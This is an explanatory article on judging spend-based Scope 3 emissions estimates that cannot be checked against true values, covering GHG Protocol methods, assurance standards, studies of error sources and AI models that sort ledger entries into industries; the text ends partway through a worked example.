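# Overseeing AI-produced estimates that cannot be checked against a true value

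## What is an estimate with no checkable true value?

Companies publish figures for many things that nobody has measured. A common example is the greenhouse gases that a firm's suppliers emitted last year, which the firm reports in tonnes based on a calculation. Nobody has the ground truth for such an estimate, meaning the true value against which someone could score it. AI systems have begun to produce figures of this kind. For instance, *Sustainability reporting*, by Aaron Saw of the accountancy body ACCA, describes a software company building an AI-assisted system to derive sustainability data from financial records.

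An auditor or reader overseeing such an estimate has to decide how far to rely on it without ever being able to check whether it is right. Accountants faced this problem before AI produced any of the estimates, and they already sign formal conclusions on estimates they cannot verify.

### How companies estimate emissions they cannot see

Carbon accounting sorts a company's emissions into three scopes. Scope 1 covers sources the company owns or controls, such as its boilers and vans. Scope 2 covers the generation of the electricity, steam, heating and cooling it buys. Scope 3 covers the rest of the value chain, from mining the ore used in a machine it buys to burning fuel in the products it sells. Accountants express all the gases in one unit, carbon dioxide equivalent (CO2e), which weights each gas by how much it warms the atmosphere.

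A company can usually work out its Scope 1 and 2 emissions from its own meters and fuel bills, but its Scope 3 emissions come from other firms' activities. Saw lists some of the obstacles to measuring them: suppliers lack detailed data, reporting boundaries are hard to draw, staff do not know what to collect, and the measurement methods are still new.

So companies calculate emissions, and most corporate carbon accounts are based on rules from GHG Protocol, which sets out the method in its *Technical Guidance for Calculating Scope 3 Emissions* (2023). The company multiplies a measure of activity, such as litres of fuel or kilograms of steel, by an emission factor, which converts the activity into emissions. For purchased goods, the guidance ranks four methods by how closely they relate to the actual supplier. The first uses the supplier's own figure for the product. The second, a hybrid method,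 fills gaps in the supplier's data with averages. The third, the average-data method, multiplies the weight of goods bought by an industry-average factor. The fourth, the spend-based method, needs only the company's accounts and multiplies the money spent by average emissions per pound spent in the supplier's industry.

For example, a company might spend £10m on machinery, £5m on steel products and £20m on services in one year. The factors in this example are illustrative and do not come from a database.

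| Purchase | Spending | Factor (kg CO2e per £) | Estimated emissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machinery | £10m | 0.4 | 4,000 tonnes |
| Steel products | £5m | 1.2 | 6,000 tonnes |
| Services | £20m | 0.1 | 2,000 tonnes |
| Total | £35m | | 12,000 tonnes |

Steel accounts for a seventh of the money and half of the estimate. Nobody has visited a supplier, read a meter or weighed any steel.

Most spend-based factors come from input-output models, which combine tables of trade between industries with data on each industry's emissions. A pound spent on steel pays for some of the steelworks' fuel, part of the ore and electricity the steelworks bought, part of the diesel the mine bought, and so on up the supply chain. If a matrix A holds what each industry buys from every other per pound of its output, and a row e holds direct emissions per pound, the full factors are e + eA + eA² + …, which sums to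 e(I − A)⁻¹. In an example from GHG Protocol, a model's factor for paper mills is 1,520 tonnes of CO2e per $1m of revenue, or 1.52 kg per dollar.

The model's advantage is that it covers the whole economy, but it gives every firm in an industry the same average. If the example company had paid £6m for the same steel, its estimate would have risen by 1,200 tonnes even though actual emissions had not increased.

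Some respondents to a GHG Protocol survey in 2022 and 2023 wanted the spend-based method removed, while others argued that many companies could not comply with the rules without it, according to GHG Protocol's *Discussion Paper A.1 Scope 3, Inventory Quality*. The same paper cites a 2022 study of public company reports in which 82% of the Scope 3 accounting used secondary data, meaning data from outside the company's own value chain. Fewer than half of the inventories had been verified at all.

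### Four reasons why nobody can check the value

A missing ground truth can mean several different things, and what a reviewer can do about it depends on which one applies.

Some estimates cannot be checked yet because the true value lies in the future. If a company forecasts that it will emit 9,000 tonnes in 2030, nobody can check that figure until 2030, and then only if someone measures the emissions. ACCA (2026), in guidance written with the accountants' body CA ANZ, stresses that until then assurance covers how the company prepared and disclosed the forecast, not whether the forecast outcome will occur.

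Some figures that look historical also contain forecasts. Under GHG Protocol's *Corporate Value Chain (Scope 3) Accounting and Reporting Standard* (2011), a carmaker's report for a given year includes the emissions it expects the cars it sold that year to cause over their lifetimes. GHG Protocol warns readers not to take these as emissions that have already occurred. The figure cannot be checked later unless the carmaker tracks the cars.

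Other values can be measured, but doing so is expensive. For example, a supplier has invoices or meter readings for last year's fuel use, but its customer lacks the number because collecting it takes time and money. GHG Protocol describes a coffee company with 100 suppliers, ten of which provide 85% of the beans. The company may collect data from those ten and extrapolate to the rest. A reviewer who doubts the extrapolation can pay to measure at least a sample of the remaining ninety, which is a much better position than most reviewers of Scope 3 figures are in. Even so, GHG Protocol cautions that a supplier's own data may be less accurate than an industry average, partly because the supplier often has to divide its emissions among many products.

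When the exercise is extended to several thousand suppliers and the firms that supply them, much of the total cannot be measured, because nobody ever observed the values. A definite quantity of gas entered the atmosphere last year, but many of the firms kept no adequate record of their emissions, and nobody can go back to measure them.

GHG Protocol uses the term "parameter uncertainty" for doubt about how close the data are to the true but unknown values, and companies can quantify it. In one of its examples, a company estimates its business travel emissions at 155,000 tonnes of CO2e, with 95% confidence that the true value lies between 140,000 and 170,000. This range follows from the uncertainties somebody assigned to the inputs, whereas the margin of error on a scale or thermometer comes from testing the instrument against a known standard. If the assigned uncertainties were too narrow,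 quite possibly nobody will ever find out.

The last group consists of values that people partly fix by convention. Suppose a plant makes printer toner along with other goods, and its electricity causes 10,000 tonnes of emissions a year. Accountants use the term "allocation" for dividing those emissions among the products. In an example from GHG Protocol, toner receives 30% of a facility's electricity if the company divides by the number of units produced, and 40% if it divides by economic value. Applied to this plant, those percentages give toner either 3,000 or 4,000 tonnes. Even a perfect meter on the whole plant would not settle the toner's share.

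### What "error" means when a convention sets the value

For forecasts, costly measurements and unobserved values, error is, as usual, the difference between the estimate and the true value. If the steel in the running example caused 7,500 tonnes, the estimate of 6,000 is 1,500 tonnes too low, even if nobody ever finds out.

The two toner figures differ by 1,000 tonnes because they use different allocation methods, and neither is wrong. GHG Protocol calls variation that comes from the choice of method "scenario uncertainty". A company can still get an allocation wrong by breaking a rule. It might make an arithmetic mistake, disclose one method and use another, or mix methods within one plant. For example, if it gave toner 30% by units and everything else 60% by value, 1,000 tonnes would be assigned to no product. GHG Protocol's guidance is to use one allocation factor throughout a facility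 and to make the shares add up to 100%.

Some choices of convention are also better than others. GHG Protocol asks companies to use the method that best reflects how production causes the emissions, and it advises caution about dividing by price where a brand name drives the price. It prefers that companies avoid allocation where they can, for instance by metering each production line separately. A meter on the toner line would settle much of the argument by measurement. No comparable measurement is possible for a lobster boat that also lands other fish, because the same fuel catches both. The answer is therefore only partly fixed by convention, and how much of it can be measured varies from case to case.

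Conventions also change, so a figure that follows today's rules may break later ones even if nobody's emissions have changed. In March 2026, GHG Protocol's *Scope 3 Standard Revisions* (2026) set out draft text that would no longer let a company claim a share of a supplier's company-wide emissions unless the supplier's operations were fairly uniform. The text is not final. GHG Protocol (2026) has since announced a single corporate standard with the International Organization for Standardization, with consultation in the second quarter of 2027 and publication in the last quarter of 2028.

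Real estimates tend to mix these kinds of doubt. One example comes from life cycle assessment, which adds up a product's environmental effects from raw material to disposal. *An Expert-grounded benchmark of General Purpose LLMs in LCA* (Donaldson, Balaji and colleagues, 2025) cites published estimates for bioenergy that range from −56 to 163 grams of CO2e per megajoule, depending on assumptions about soil and on where the analyst draws the boundary of the system. What happens in the soil is a matter of fact, even if it is hard to establish, but the analyst has to choose the boundary. A reader who sees only the range cannot tell how far more research would narrow it.

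The 6,000 tonnes for steel in the running example are mixed in the same way. Nobody observed the emissions of the furnaces that made the steel, and an input-output model divides an industry's emissions in proportion to spending, which is a convention.

### Assurance and the oversight problem

Assurance is a conclusion by an independent practitioner, who may be an auditor or another professional, on information that a company reports. It comes at two levels. Reasonable assurance, the stronger of the two, is high but not absolute, according to *ISSA 5000 Sustainability Assurance Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) from the IAASB, the board that wrote the international standard for this work. The practitioner states this conclusion positively, to the effect that the company prepared the information properly. For limited assurance, the practitioner does less work and states the conclusion negatively.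 *ISSA 5000 Bulletin 1* (2025), from Kenya's accountancy institute, ICPAK, explains that the practitioner reports that nothing came to light to suggest the information is materially wrong.

"Materially" refers to materiality, the size of misstatement that could reasonably change the decisions of users, who are mainly investors and lenders. Suppose a difference of 600 tonnes would change a lender's view of the example company. Using a steel factor of 1.32 instead of 1.2 would then be material, since that alone adds 600 tonnes. A practitioner could confirm a bank balance by writing to the bank, but nobody can confirm the true emissions per pound of this company's steel.

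According to ACCA, as uncertainty grows, the practitioner's work shifts from verifying outcomes to judging whether the assumptions, methods and disclosures are reasonable. For the 12,000 tonnes, a reviewer can trace the £5m to invoices and check that it was spent on steel products. The reviewer can also ask why the company used spending if it knew the weight of the steel, and look for a record of where the 1.2 came from. Other checks are how far the total moves under another plausible factor, and whether a second estimate, built from tonnage, is close to the first. The reviewer can examine only the inputs, method, records, ranges and agreement with other evidence, and a figure could do well on all of these and still be far from the truth.

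Under draft revisions from GHG Protocol, a company that has its Scope 3 emissions checked by a third party would have to label them as verified, partly verified or not verified. The label would apply to spend-based figures as well as measured ones. "Verified" would therefore mean that somebody independent had reviewed the work, but readers of published reports may easily miss that it would not mean anyone had compared the result with the real emissions.

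Testing AI systems on this kind of work raises the same difficulty, because testers usually score a model's answers against known correct ones. Donaldson and colleagues point out that life cycle assessment has no well-defined ground truth, and that many products have only a handful of studies, or none that apply. A model may therefore lose marks for a factually correct answer that differs from the benchmark figure only because the benchmark contains no comparable study. In their own test, they instead had seventeen experienced practitioners judge the answers on criteria such as scientific accuracy, the quality of the explanation and whether the cited sources existed.

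## How wrong are spend-based emissions estimates?

Researchers have no true value against which to check a spend-based estimate, so they gauge its error by comparing it with other figures. Some run the same purchases through a second model, some build a rival estimate from the weights and materials of the goods, and some use firms' measurements of their own emissions. These figures have faults too, which probably account for part of the "error" in some well-known comparisons. Roughly, the comparisons suggest that a spend-based figure for a single product can easily be wrong by a factor of two or more. Totals over many products disagree less, though often still by tens of per cent.

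### The same goods at different prices

A higher price raises a spend-based estimate even when the goods are the same. If the example company had paid £10m instead of £5m for the same steel, the estimate would have doubled from 6,000 to 12,000 tonnes. The trade magazine NZ Manufacturer (2026) calls this a known limitation of the method.

Suppose the company buys q tonnes of steel at p pounds per tonne, and making each tonne emits g kilograms. The true emissions are qg, and the spend-based estimate is qpf, where f is the emission factor. The two are equal only if f = g/p, so a company that pays twice the usual price needs half the usual factor. The people who compile factors don't know what any particular buyer paid, so they use an industry average.

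Prices for the same commodity vary a good deal, partly because customers who place large orders tend to pay less per unit. In *Price Variance in Hybrid-LCA Leads to Significant Uncertainty in Carbon Footprints* (2021), researchers at the University of Freiburg estimated how much this variation affects carbon footprints. They used trade records that give both the value and the weight of goods shipped between countries to work out a spread of prices for each commodity. They then applied these spreads to a footprint of Swiss household consumption, calculated mostly from physical quantities and supplemented with an input-output model. For the part that came from the input-output model, price variation alone produced a 95% interval from 28% below the median to 90% above it. That part added only 8–14% to the footprint, so the total varied much less, but a wholly spend-based estimate has no physical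 quantities to limit the effect of price variation.

*Purchases dominate the carbon footprint of research laboratories* (De Paepe, Jeanneau and colleagues, 2024) compares input-output factors with emissions calculated directly from materials, manufacture and transport, for some simple products used in French laboratories. The two were within a factor of two for all but one of the disposable plastics. The direct figures for gas cylinders were much lower, probably because laboratories buy gas in far smaller volumes than factories do and pay far more per kilogram.

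Hospitals are a hard test for spend-based estimates because they buy some very expensive small objects and a great many cheap ones. Sawant, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A new heuristic framework for estimating indirect (Scope 3) emissions*, studied a year of purchases at the University of California, San Francisco Medical Centre, covering 25,959 products and $293m. A standard spend-based tool gave about 84,000 tonnes of CO2e. For comparison, the team found weights and materials for 492 products, estimated each one's emissions from its main material, and scaled the results up to the whole hospital. This gave about 64,000 tonnes when scaled by spending and about 44,000 when scaled by the number of items.

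The ranking of products changed more than the total did. The spend-based tool ranked spinal implants first and personal care products, a category of cheap items such as wipes and cleansing cloths, eleventh out of 44. The other two estimates both ranked personal care products first.

The rival figures are rough, though. The team scaled material emissions up to life-cycle emissions using ratios from only 11 published studies. It also excluded products whose prices were unusual for their category, which were common in categories such as spinal implants. The two rival totals are 20,000 tonnes apart, as far from each other as the higher one is from the spend-based figure. So the study gives good reason to doubt that implants dominate the hospital's emissions, but it doesn't show how far off the 84,000 figure is.

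### Broad industry categories

Even when a buyer pays the average price, the product may not be typical of its industry. An input-output model has a few hundred industries at most and applies one emissions factor to everything in each. The person or AI system that assigns each purchase to an industry may also pick the wrong one.

De Paepe and colleagues matched 1,431 categories of laboratory purchases to factors from three databases. The two American databases offered 430 factors and the French one 38. The median factor was 0.19 kg of CO2e per euro in one American database, 0.27 in the other and 0.40 in the French one. French electricity is much cleaner than American electricity, so one would expect the French factors to be lower. The researchers concluded that price levels probably couldn't explain the difference. Their best guess is that the French categories are too broad. A laboratory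 instrument, for example, shares a factor with computers and electronic products in general.

Liu, Jiang and Hertwich (2025), in *Environmental Impact of Machinery and Equipment*, studied the same problem for machinery. EXIOBASE, a model covering many countries, divides machinery and equipment into seven groups, while national models divide the same goods into 94 types in the United States and 79 in Japan. The US emission factors ranged from 0.29 to 3.7 times the EXIOBASE factor for their group. Some of that spread comes from other differences between the models, but much of it is variation within the groups, which a company using the EXIOBASE factors would not see.

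Liu and colleagues then compared the national factors with ecoinvent, a database that builds up a product's emissions process by process. The correlation was close to zero, which they call surprising. But ecoinvent's figures are also suspect here, so the result doesn't show that factors for broad industries are useless for individual machines. To compare the two sources, they had to convert ecoinvent's emissions per product into emissions per euro, and about 54% of the prices in ecoinvent are estimated from input costs, leaving out labour, profit and overheads. A price that is too low makes emissions per euro too high. One fuel-cell material came out at 53 kg of CO2e per euro, more than burning a euro's worth of coal would emit.

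They also found what looks like a plain mistake in EXIOBASE. Its factor for South Korean office machinery was as high as 5.9 kg per euro, while the factors for other kinds of Korean machinery never exceeded 0.75. The discrepancy disappeared when they substituted emissions data from Korea's own model. A company buying office equipment from Korea could have used the EXIOBASE factor in good faith and overstated the emissions from that purchase several times over.

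An earlier comparison, *How do carbon footprints from LCA and EEIOA databases compare?* (Steubing, de Koning and colleagues, 2022), avoided most of the problems with prices by using a version of EXIOBASE that records physical goods by weight and energy by energy content. Some sectors agreed well with ecoinvent, but more than half of the matched products still differed by more than a factor of two, so price conversion can't explain all of the difference.

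### The supplier's country

Steel from a mill that runs on coal power causes more emissions per tonne than the same steel from a cleaner mill, but many emission factors describe only one country. Single-region input-output models treat imports as if they were made domestically. Davis, Dumit and colleagues (2025), in *The importance of multiregional accounting for corporate carbon emissions*, looked at disclosures to CDP, a non-profit that collects environmental data from companies. Only 624 companies had named the kind of input-output model they used for purchased goods, and 75% of those used a single-region one.

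To measure the effect, the researchers built a second version of CEDA, a multiregional model with 400 industries and 65 countries, in which the United States makes everything. They ran both versions on 5,450 companies that had reported their revenues to CDP. The US-only version estimated the companies' upstream emissions in 2022 at 12.2 gigatonnes (billion tonnes) and the multiregional version at 14.1, a difference of 2.0 gigatonnes when calculated from the unrounded figures.

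Davis and colleagues put the 2.0 gigatonnes at about 10% of all the emissions those companies reported to CDP. It is about 16% of the 12.2 gigatonnes, and that percentage is more useful to a company wondering how much its own upstream estimate might rise. Several companies in one supply chain can count the same emissions, so the 2.0 gigatonnes is not an amount missing from global emissions totals.

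The average hides large differences between industries. The table gives the change in estimated upstream emissions for some of the industries that report to CDP most often.

| Industry | Multiregional estimate compared with US-only estimate |
|---|---|
| Structural products | +71.3% |
| Construction machinery | +69.7% |
| Fabricated metal | +50.6% |
| Electronic components | +39.3% |
| Truck transportation | +10.5% |
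| Chemical products | +2.2% |
| Plastics | +1.2% |

The US-only factor was higher in 29 of the 400 industries, including plastic bottles and pesticides. The US-only version understated emissions in China by about 970 million tonnes and overstated them in countries with cleaner energy, such as France and Brazil.

This comparison is between two versions of one model, and neither is the ground truth. Several of the researchers work for Watershed, the company that developed the multiregional model, and Davis chairs its science advisory board, according to Stanford Doerr School of Sustainability's *What most corporate carbon reports get wrong, and how to fix them*. However, when the researchers compared both versions' factors for cement, steel and electricity with published values, the multiregional ones agreed much better. Earlier research had also found that goods imported into the United States,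 Japan and Europe cause more emissions per dollar than domestic ones. The direction of the error is therefore fairly certain for a company that imports heavy manufactured goods, but the exact percentages depend on the model.

Companies have practical reasons to stay with single-region factors. Governments publish them for free, whereas some multiregional models require a paid licence. Switching also often raises a company's reported Scope 3 emissions, and the company then has to explain the increase. The US Environmental Protection Agency stopped work on its own model in August 2025. Davis and the model's creator, Wesley Ingwersen, have been merging it with CEDA in a free version, which they planned to release in late 2026.

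### Inflation, currency and the price behind the factor

A factor of 1.2 kg per pound applies to pounds spent in a particular year. If steel prices have risen by 15% since then and nobody adjusts for it, the estimate will be 15% too high. IBM's *Supply Chain Greenhouse Gas Emission Factors for U.S. Industries and Commodities* lists versions of the American factors in 2021, 2022 and 2024 dollars, so a user has to know which one is in the spreadsheet. Adjusting with a general price index helps only partly, because steel and software prices rarely move together. *Hybrid life-cycle assessment for robust, best-practice carbon accounting* compared several carbon models and found that matching the year of the data mattered especially for products with volatile prices.

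The data behind an emission factor can be older than the factor's price year. In the model that Davis and colleagues used to estimate emissions for 2022, the Chinese industry table dates from 2015 and the Chinese emissions data from 2014. If Chinese industry emitted less per unit of output by 2022, the model would overstate its share.

Exchange rates cause similar problems. Suppose a British company pays a fixed price in pounds for its steel and applies a factor in kilograms per dollar. If the pound falls by 10% against the dollar, the estimate also falls by 10%, even though the company buys the same steel. Converting factors to a common currency doesn't remove price differences between countries. When Liu and colleagues expressed four countries' machinery factors in euros, China's were generally the highest, mostly above 1 kg per euro. They suggest that this reflects both China's reliance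 on coal and its low machinery prices, which raise emissions per euro even when production is no more polluting.

The factor may also be based on a different price from the one the company paid. Statisticians distinguish the basic price, which is roughly what the producer receives, from the purchaser price, which adds trade margins, transport costs and taxes. Suppose the example company buys its £5m of steel from a merchant, and £1m of that is the merchant's margin and delivery charge. A factor based on the basic price should be multiplied by the remaining £4m, which gives 4,800 tonnes. Multiplying it by the full £5m gives 6,000 tonnes, which overstates the emissions from making the steel by a quarter. The merchant's warehouse and lorries also cause some emissions, but these need a separate factor. If the purchase records also include 20% VAT and the factor is for tax-free prices, the VAT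 alone makes the estimate for every purchase 20% too high.

Databases differ in where they stop counting emissions, and the difference is not always obvious. De Paepe and colleagues note that the French factors and those from CEDA stop at the factory gate, while the other American set continues to the point of sale. Transport was usually less than 10% of emissions for the products they checked directly, but it reached 40% for some cylinders of high-purity nitrogen.

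### Testing factors against firms' own emissions

A more direct test is to compare firms' measured emissions with what their industry factor predicts. *Understanding The Accuracy Of Spend Based Emission Factors In GHG Accounting* (2025), from the certification body NQA, does roughly this for more than 50 NQA clients in 28 industries, all with independently verified inventories. It compares their Scope 1 and 2 emissions with factors from Britain's Office for National Statistics (ONS). For 77% of the clients, actual emissions were below the factor, by a median of 88%. For the other 23%, they were above it, by a median of 126% and an average of 623%.

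The emissions factors behind those poor results may have been the wrong ones to use. ONS divides an industry's emissions by its gross value added, which is the value of what the industry produces minus the cost of the materials and services it uses up. Value added is less than sales for any firm that buys inputs, so emissions per pound of value added are higher than emissions per pound of sales.

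An invented industry has £100m of sales, £40m of value added and 20,000 tonnes of emissions, so it emits 0.5 kg per pound of value added and 0.2 kg per pound of sales. An average firm with £10m of sales emits 2,000 tonnes. Multiplying its sales by 0.5, the factor for value added, gives 5,000 tonnes, and the firm's actual emissions then appear to be 60% below the industry average.

NQA mentions that ONS divides emissions by value added, and then describes organisations multiplying the result by their spending. It does not say whether it compared its clients' emissions with their turnover or their value added. If it used turnover, the mismatch between turnover and value added could account for a large part of the shortfall. The effect would be strongest in industries that buy in most of what they sell.

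The ONS factors also push estimates down. ONS describes them as covering direct emissions only, so they leave out purchased electricity, which NQA's clients count in Scope 2, and the rest of the supply chain, which a Scope 3 estimate for purchased goods is supposed to include. ONS notes that the environment department, Defra, publishes the carbon footprint figures, which do follow supply chains. Multiplying a company's spending by an ONS intensity can therefore give an estimate that is too high or too low, depending on which error is larger in its industry.

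Even with the right denominator, most firms could easily fall below a correct average. For example, if nine of ten equal-sized firms emit 0.5 kg per pound of sales and the tenth emits 5.5, the industry average is 1.0. Nine firms are 50% below it and one is 450% above it, but a customer who buys equally from all ten gets exactly the right total. NQA's results are similarly lopsided. Weighting its two averages by the number of clients in each group gives an overall figure roughly 80% above the factor. After NQA removed six of the 28 industries as outliers, the average was 63% below the factor. Because the result changes sign when those industries are removed, it is weak evidence of bias in either direction, but much better evidence that an industry average reveals little about one supplier.

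### Figures from suppliers

Companies can instead ask suppliers for their own emissions. A common method assigns each customer a share of a supplier's total footprint in proportion to its purchases. *Volatile company carbon footprints skew Scope 3 estimates, study finds* (Trellis, 2025) reports on a study of how stable these footprints are, by the University of St Gallen and ctrl+s, a climate technology company in Berlin. The study followed the footprints that 62 European companies had disclosed to CDP over five years from a 2018 baseline, and all 62 showed strong swings. The total for the technology company Philips nearly doubled in one year and was back below the baseline a year later.

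Moritz Nill, the chief executive of ctrl+s, told Trellis that real reduction measures would change a footprint by about 2% a year. The researchers have not yet traced the causes of the larger swings, but an illuminem article about the study suggests that they can occur when firms buy or sell subsidiaries, change their mix of products or update their accounting methods. A customer's Scope 3 figure could jump because a supplier acquired a business that makes something the customer never buys.

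These companies had emissions targets and top CDP ratings, so less committed firms are unlikely to do better. Volatility can reflect real changes, since a company that doubles in size through a merger may well double its emissions. But it still makes a supplier's company-wide footprint a poor stand-in for the emissions of one product. ctrl+s has a commercial interest in the question. Nill recommends keeping standard emission factors and adjusting them for specific measures that suppliers have taken, and using footprints for individual products in the long term. The draft GHG Protocol rule against claiming a share of a mixed supplier's total is consistent with that advice.

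### The 2,480% claim

The largest reported error comes from Carbon Responsible, a London data company. Its press release, which Mondo Visione published as *Traditional Carbon Models Overestimate Scope 3 Emissions By Up To 2,480%* (2025), compares input-output estimates with verified 2023 emissions for a sample of FTSE 100 companies. An estimate that is 2,480% too high would be nearly 26 times the verified figure. That same month, the company had launched Ada, an AI-powered alternative to such estimates, and it gives Ada's error as 80%. It compares the 80% with the 2,480% to claim that Ada is "30 times more accurate" and a 97% improvement.

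The figure of "up to" 2,480% is the worst case. The release gives no typical error, sample size or method, so a reader can't tell whether the median company's estimate was out by 2,000% or 20%. Elsewhere it gives Ada's accuracy as 90%, without explaining how that fits with an error of 80%. Matt Paver, the chief operating officer, told the pensions magazine IPE that some mining and fossil-fuel companies had even larger overestimates, and that his company had removed them as outliers.

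Paver also described the benchmark as "verified, directly-measured emissions". That is doubtful for Scope 3, because even verified figures usually rest on secondary data, some of it spend-based. A large gap could mean that the input-output estimate is far too high, that the verified inventory leaves out major categories, or both. The claim is very weak evidence about spend-based error in general, though it does confirm that an input-output estimate for a single company can differ greatly from the company's published figure.

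Carbon Responsible had also said that PCAF, a partnership that develops carbon accounting methods for banks and investors, endorsed input-output models. PCAF's executive director, Angélica Afanador, rejected this. Afanador accepted that the models can be imprecise and said that PCAF gives them its lowest data quality score. Afanador described them as a starting point that fills gaps and helps institutions find the sectors where better data would be most useful. In Portfolio Adviser's *Carbon accounting models overestimate Scope 3 emissions by up to 2,480%*, Afanador added that institutions should not put off starting because data is hard to get.

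### Spending as a way to find the hotspots

Afanador's reply is the usual defence of the method, and it is a good one. A company already has complete purchase records when it starts, whereas collecting weights or supplier data for thousands of products takes years. NZ Manufacturer recommends using spending to get a baseline for every category, then replacing the estimates with specific data where that improves accuracy. NQA considers spend-based factors suitable where no alternative exists. Davis, for Stanford, conceded that perfect supply-chain data would be better than all of these models, but thought companies were unlikely to get it without much stricter regulation than anyone is proposing.

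De Paepe and colleagues sensibly kept the input-output factors for 91% of their purchase categories and replaced the rest with factors from product calculations or the accounts of laboratory suppliers. The replacements were concentrated on specialised goods that industry averages represent poorly. They still assigned an uncertainty of 80% to every factor, which they describe as common practice for factors per unit of money.

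Screening depends on ranking purchases correctly, but price distorts the ranking. At the San Francisco hospital, a manager following the spend-based list would have started with spinal implants and left the wipes for later. Davis and colleagues likewise found that the largest upstream sources changed when they replaced the US-only model with the multiregional one. Screening by spending probably works well for telling steel from consultancy, where emissions per pound spent differ enormously, but it works much less well for choosing between two kinds of medical supplies. A simple precaution is to rank purchases by weight or number of items as well, and to look closely at anything near the top of either list.

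### Which errors cancel in a total

Some of these errors are as likely to raise the estimate for a purchase as to lower it. The company overpays for some goods and gets a bargain on others, and some products it buys are dirtier than their industry's average while others are cleaner. These errors partly offset each other in a total over many purchases. Liu and colleagues cite earlier work that put the uncertainty of machinery footprints at 50–130% for individual products, but at only 2–16% for the consumption footprints of whole countries.

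The French laboratories show the same pattern. The median factors in the two American databases were 0.19 and 0.27 kg per euro, a difference of about 40%. When weighted by what the laboratories bought, the average factors were 0.28 and 0.34, which differ by about 20%.

The evidence from food purchases at Stanford University is more mixed. In a master's thesis, *Scope 3 Emissions from Purchased Goods*, Grekin (2022) estimated emissions from the university's 2019 purchases using several sets of factors, some per kilogram and some per dollar. The highest total was about 2.5 times the lowest. The weight-based totals averaged 10,543 tonnes and the spend-based totals averaged 11,282, a difference of 7%. But the weight-based totals varied more than the spend-based ones, and a university normally picks one set of factors, so its estimate could fall anywhere in the range. The similar averages therefore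 don't prove that spending works as well as weight, and they don't show that either average is near the truth. The thesis does show that estimates based on weight are also uncertain, because researchers disagree about emissions per kilogram too.

Errors also don't cancel out when one purchase dominates. In the running example, steel makes up half of the estimate, so if its emission factor is 50% too low, no overestimate elsewhere is large enough to offset the error.

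Other errors affect most lines in the same direction, so adding more purchases does not remove them. Examples are VAT left in the purchase records, a missed inflation adjustment and a factor per pound of value added. The assumption that foreign suppliers resemble American ones is mostly this kind of error too, since the multiregional factors were higher in all but 29 of the 400 industries. The total for a company with 10,000 suppliers can look stable and precise and still be 16% too low.

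### Why trends can mislead

Davis and colleagues argue that year-to-year changes matter more for planning reductions than accuracy in any single year. A spend-based estimate can get the percentage change right even when the level is wrong, but only if the percentage error stays the same, as when a factor is 30% too high every year. When prices change, so does the error.

Suppose the example company buys 5,000 tonnes of steel in each of two years. Its supplier cuts emissions by 2% in the second year, in line with Nill's estimate of a real annual reduction, and the company keeps using the same factor of 1.2.

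| | Year 1 | Year 2 if the price rises 10% | Year 2 if the price falls 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending | £5.0m | £5.5m | £4.5m |
| Actual emissions | 7,500 tonnes | 7,350 tonnes | 7,350 tonnes |
| Spend-based estimate | 6,000 tonnes | 6,600 tonnes | 5,400 tonnes |

The company reports a 10% increase in emissions in one case and a 10% cut in the other, although its real emissions fall by 2% in both. Neither figure reflects the supplier's improvement, because an industry factor changes only when its publisher updates it, and then it reflects the whole industry. If the purchasing department negotiates a discount, the company will report lower emissions.

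Updating the factor can also create a false trend. Paver's objection has some merit here, because a company can meet a reduction target by switching to a model that gives lower numbers, without cutting its emissions. Switching from a US-only model to a multiregional one would usually raise the numbers. Readers can compare the years only if the company has recalculated the earlier ones with the same model.

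The choice of model can even reverse the direction of an estimated trend. Davis and colleagues traced upstream emissions per dollar of revenue for selected Indian industries from 2010 to 2020. The multiregional model showed them rising, while the US-based model showed them falling because it was tracking changes in American industry.

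## What do AI models do when they produce an emissions estimate?

To help produce an emissions estimate, an AI model can sort purchase records into industry categories, choose an emission factor from a database, predict a company's whole footprint from its financial data, or write the figure directly. When the model only sorts or chooses, the emission factor still comes from a published source that a reviewer can look up, but a figure it predicts or writes may have no source outside the model.

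Researchers have tested systems for each use, and some scores are above 90%. None of these scores measures how close an estimate came to actual emissions, because nobody knew what those were.

| What the model does | Input | Output | What testers compare it with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorts purchases | Ledger text | An industry category | The category a person chose |
| Chooses a factor | A description of a product or activity | An entry in a factor database | The entry that people accepted |
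| Predicts a footprint | Sector, country, revenue, staff numbers | A company's tonnes of CO2e | The figure the company reported |
| Writes a figure or inventory | A question, sometimes with documents | A number or a list of processes | What experts found in documents |

### Sorting purchase records into industries

A large company's ledger has thousands of lines, each with an amount and a few words of description. The model assigns each line to an industry, and ordinary software then calculates emissions from the amount and the industry. The assignment can go wrong because the description is too vague, the model picks the wrong industry, or the line is not a purchase. Salaries and taxes, for example, appear in ledgers but should get no emissions.

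*Supply chain emission estimation using large language models* (Jain, Padmanaban and colleagues, 2023) describes an early system from IBM's research laboratories. The researchers created about 18,000 sample expense descriptions covering 66 broad categories of an American input-output model, and trained small language models on most of them. On 1,859 test descriptions, the best model had an F1 score of 87%. F1 combines the share of the model's assignments to a category that are right with the share of the descriptions belonging there that it finds. Simpler methods based on word statistics scored 69–72%, and language models with no training on ledger text scored 27–44%.

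The sample descriptions, such as "Farm crop packaging materials cost", are tidier than many real ledger entries. Using only 66 categories, rather than the more than 380 in the full input-output model, makes the sorting easier. But each factor then covers a more mixed group of products, so a model can score better at sorting and still produce a worse estimate. Some commercial products already do this kind of sorting, such as IBM's AI Assist, which assigns spending descriptions to Scope 3 categories.

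Scores are much lower when there are more categories. In *ATLAS*, Dumit, Rao and colleagues (2024) built a test for Watershed with 295 categories and 10,000 account names, which a language model made up to resemble those in private company ledgers. The best of four systems gave a language model 50 labelled examples with each query and chose the right category 57.3% of the time. The right category was among its top three choices 72.2% of the time for the made-up names and 61.4% for the private ledgers.

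Even these scores depend on how the tester divides the data. *Spend Classification Without Leakage* (2026) examined 1,258,167 purchase lines, each with a commodity code, from two American state government sources. When the lines were divided at random into training and test data, three in five test lines had text that also appeared in the training data, so a model could score well by repeating answers it had already seen. In one of the sources, 47.6% of the lines also had conflicting labels, where the same text was given different codes, and a model that reads only the text cannot match them all.

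### One steel order coded as services

Suppose the example company's £5m of steel includes a £1m order that the ledger describes as "processing and delivery, annual contract". A model reasonably codes the order as services, so its estimated emissions drop from 1,200 tonnes to 100. The company's records now look like this:

| Purchase | Spending | Factor (kg CO2e per £) | Estimated emissions |
|---|---|---|---|
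| Machinery | £10m | 0.4 | 4,000 tonnes |
| Steel products | £4m | 1.2 | 4,800 tonnes |
| Services | £21m | 0.1 | 2,100 tonnes |
| Total | £35m | | 10,900 tonnes |

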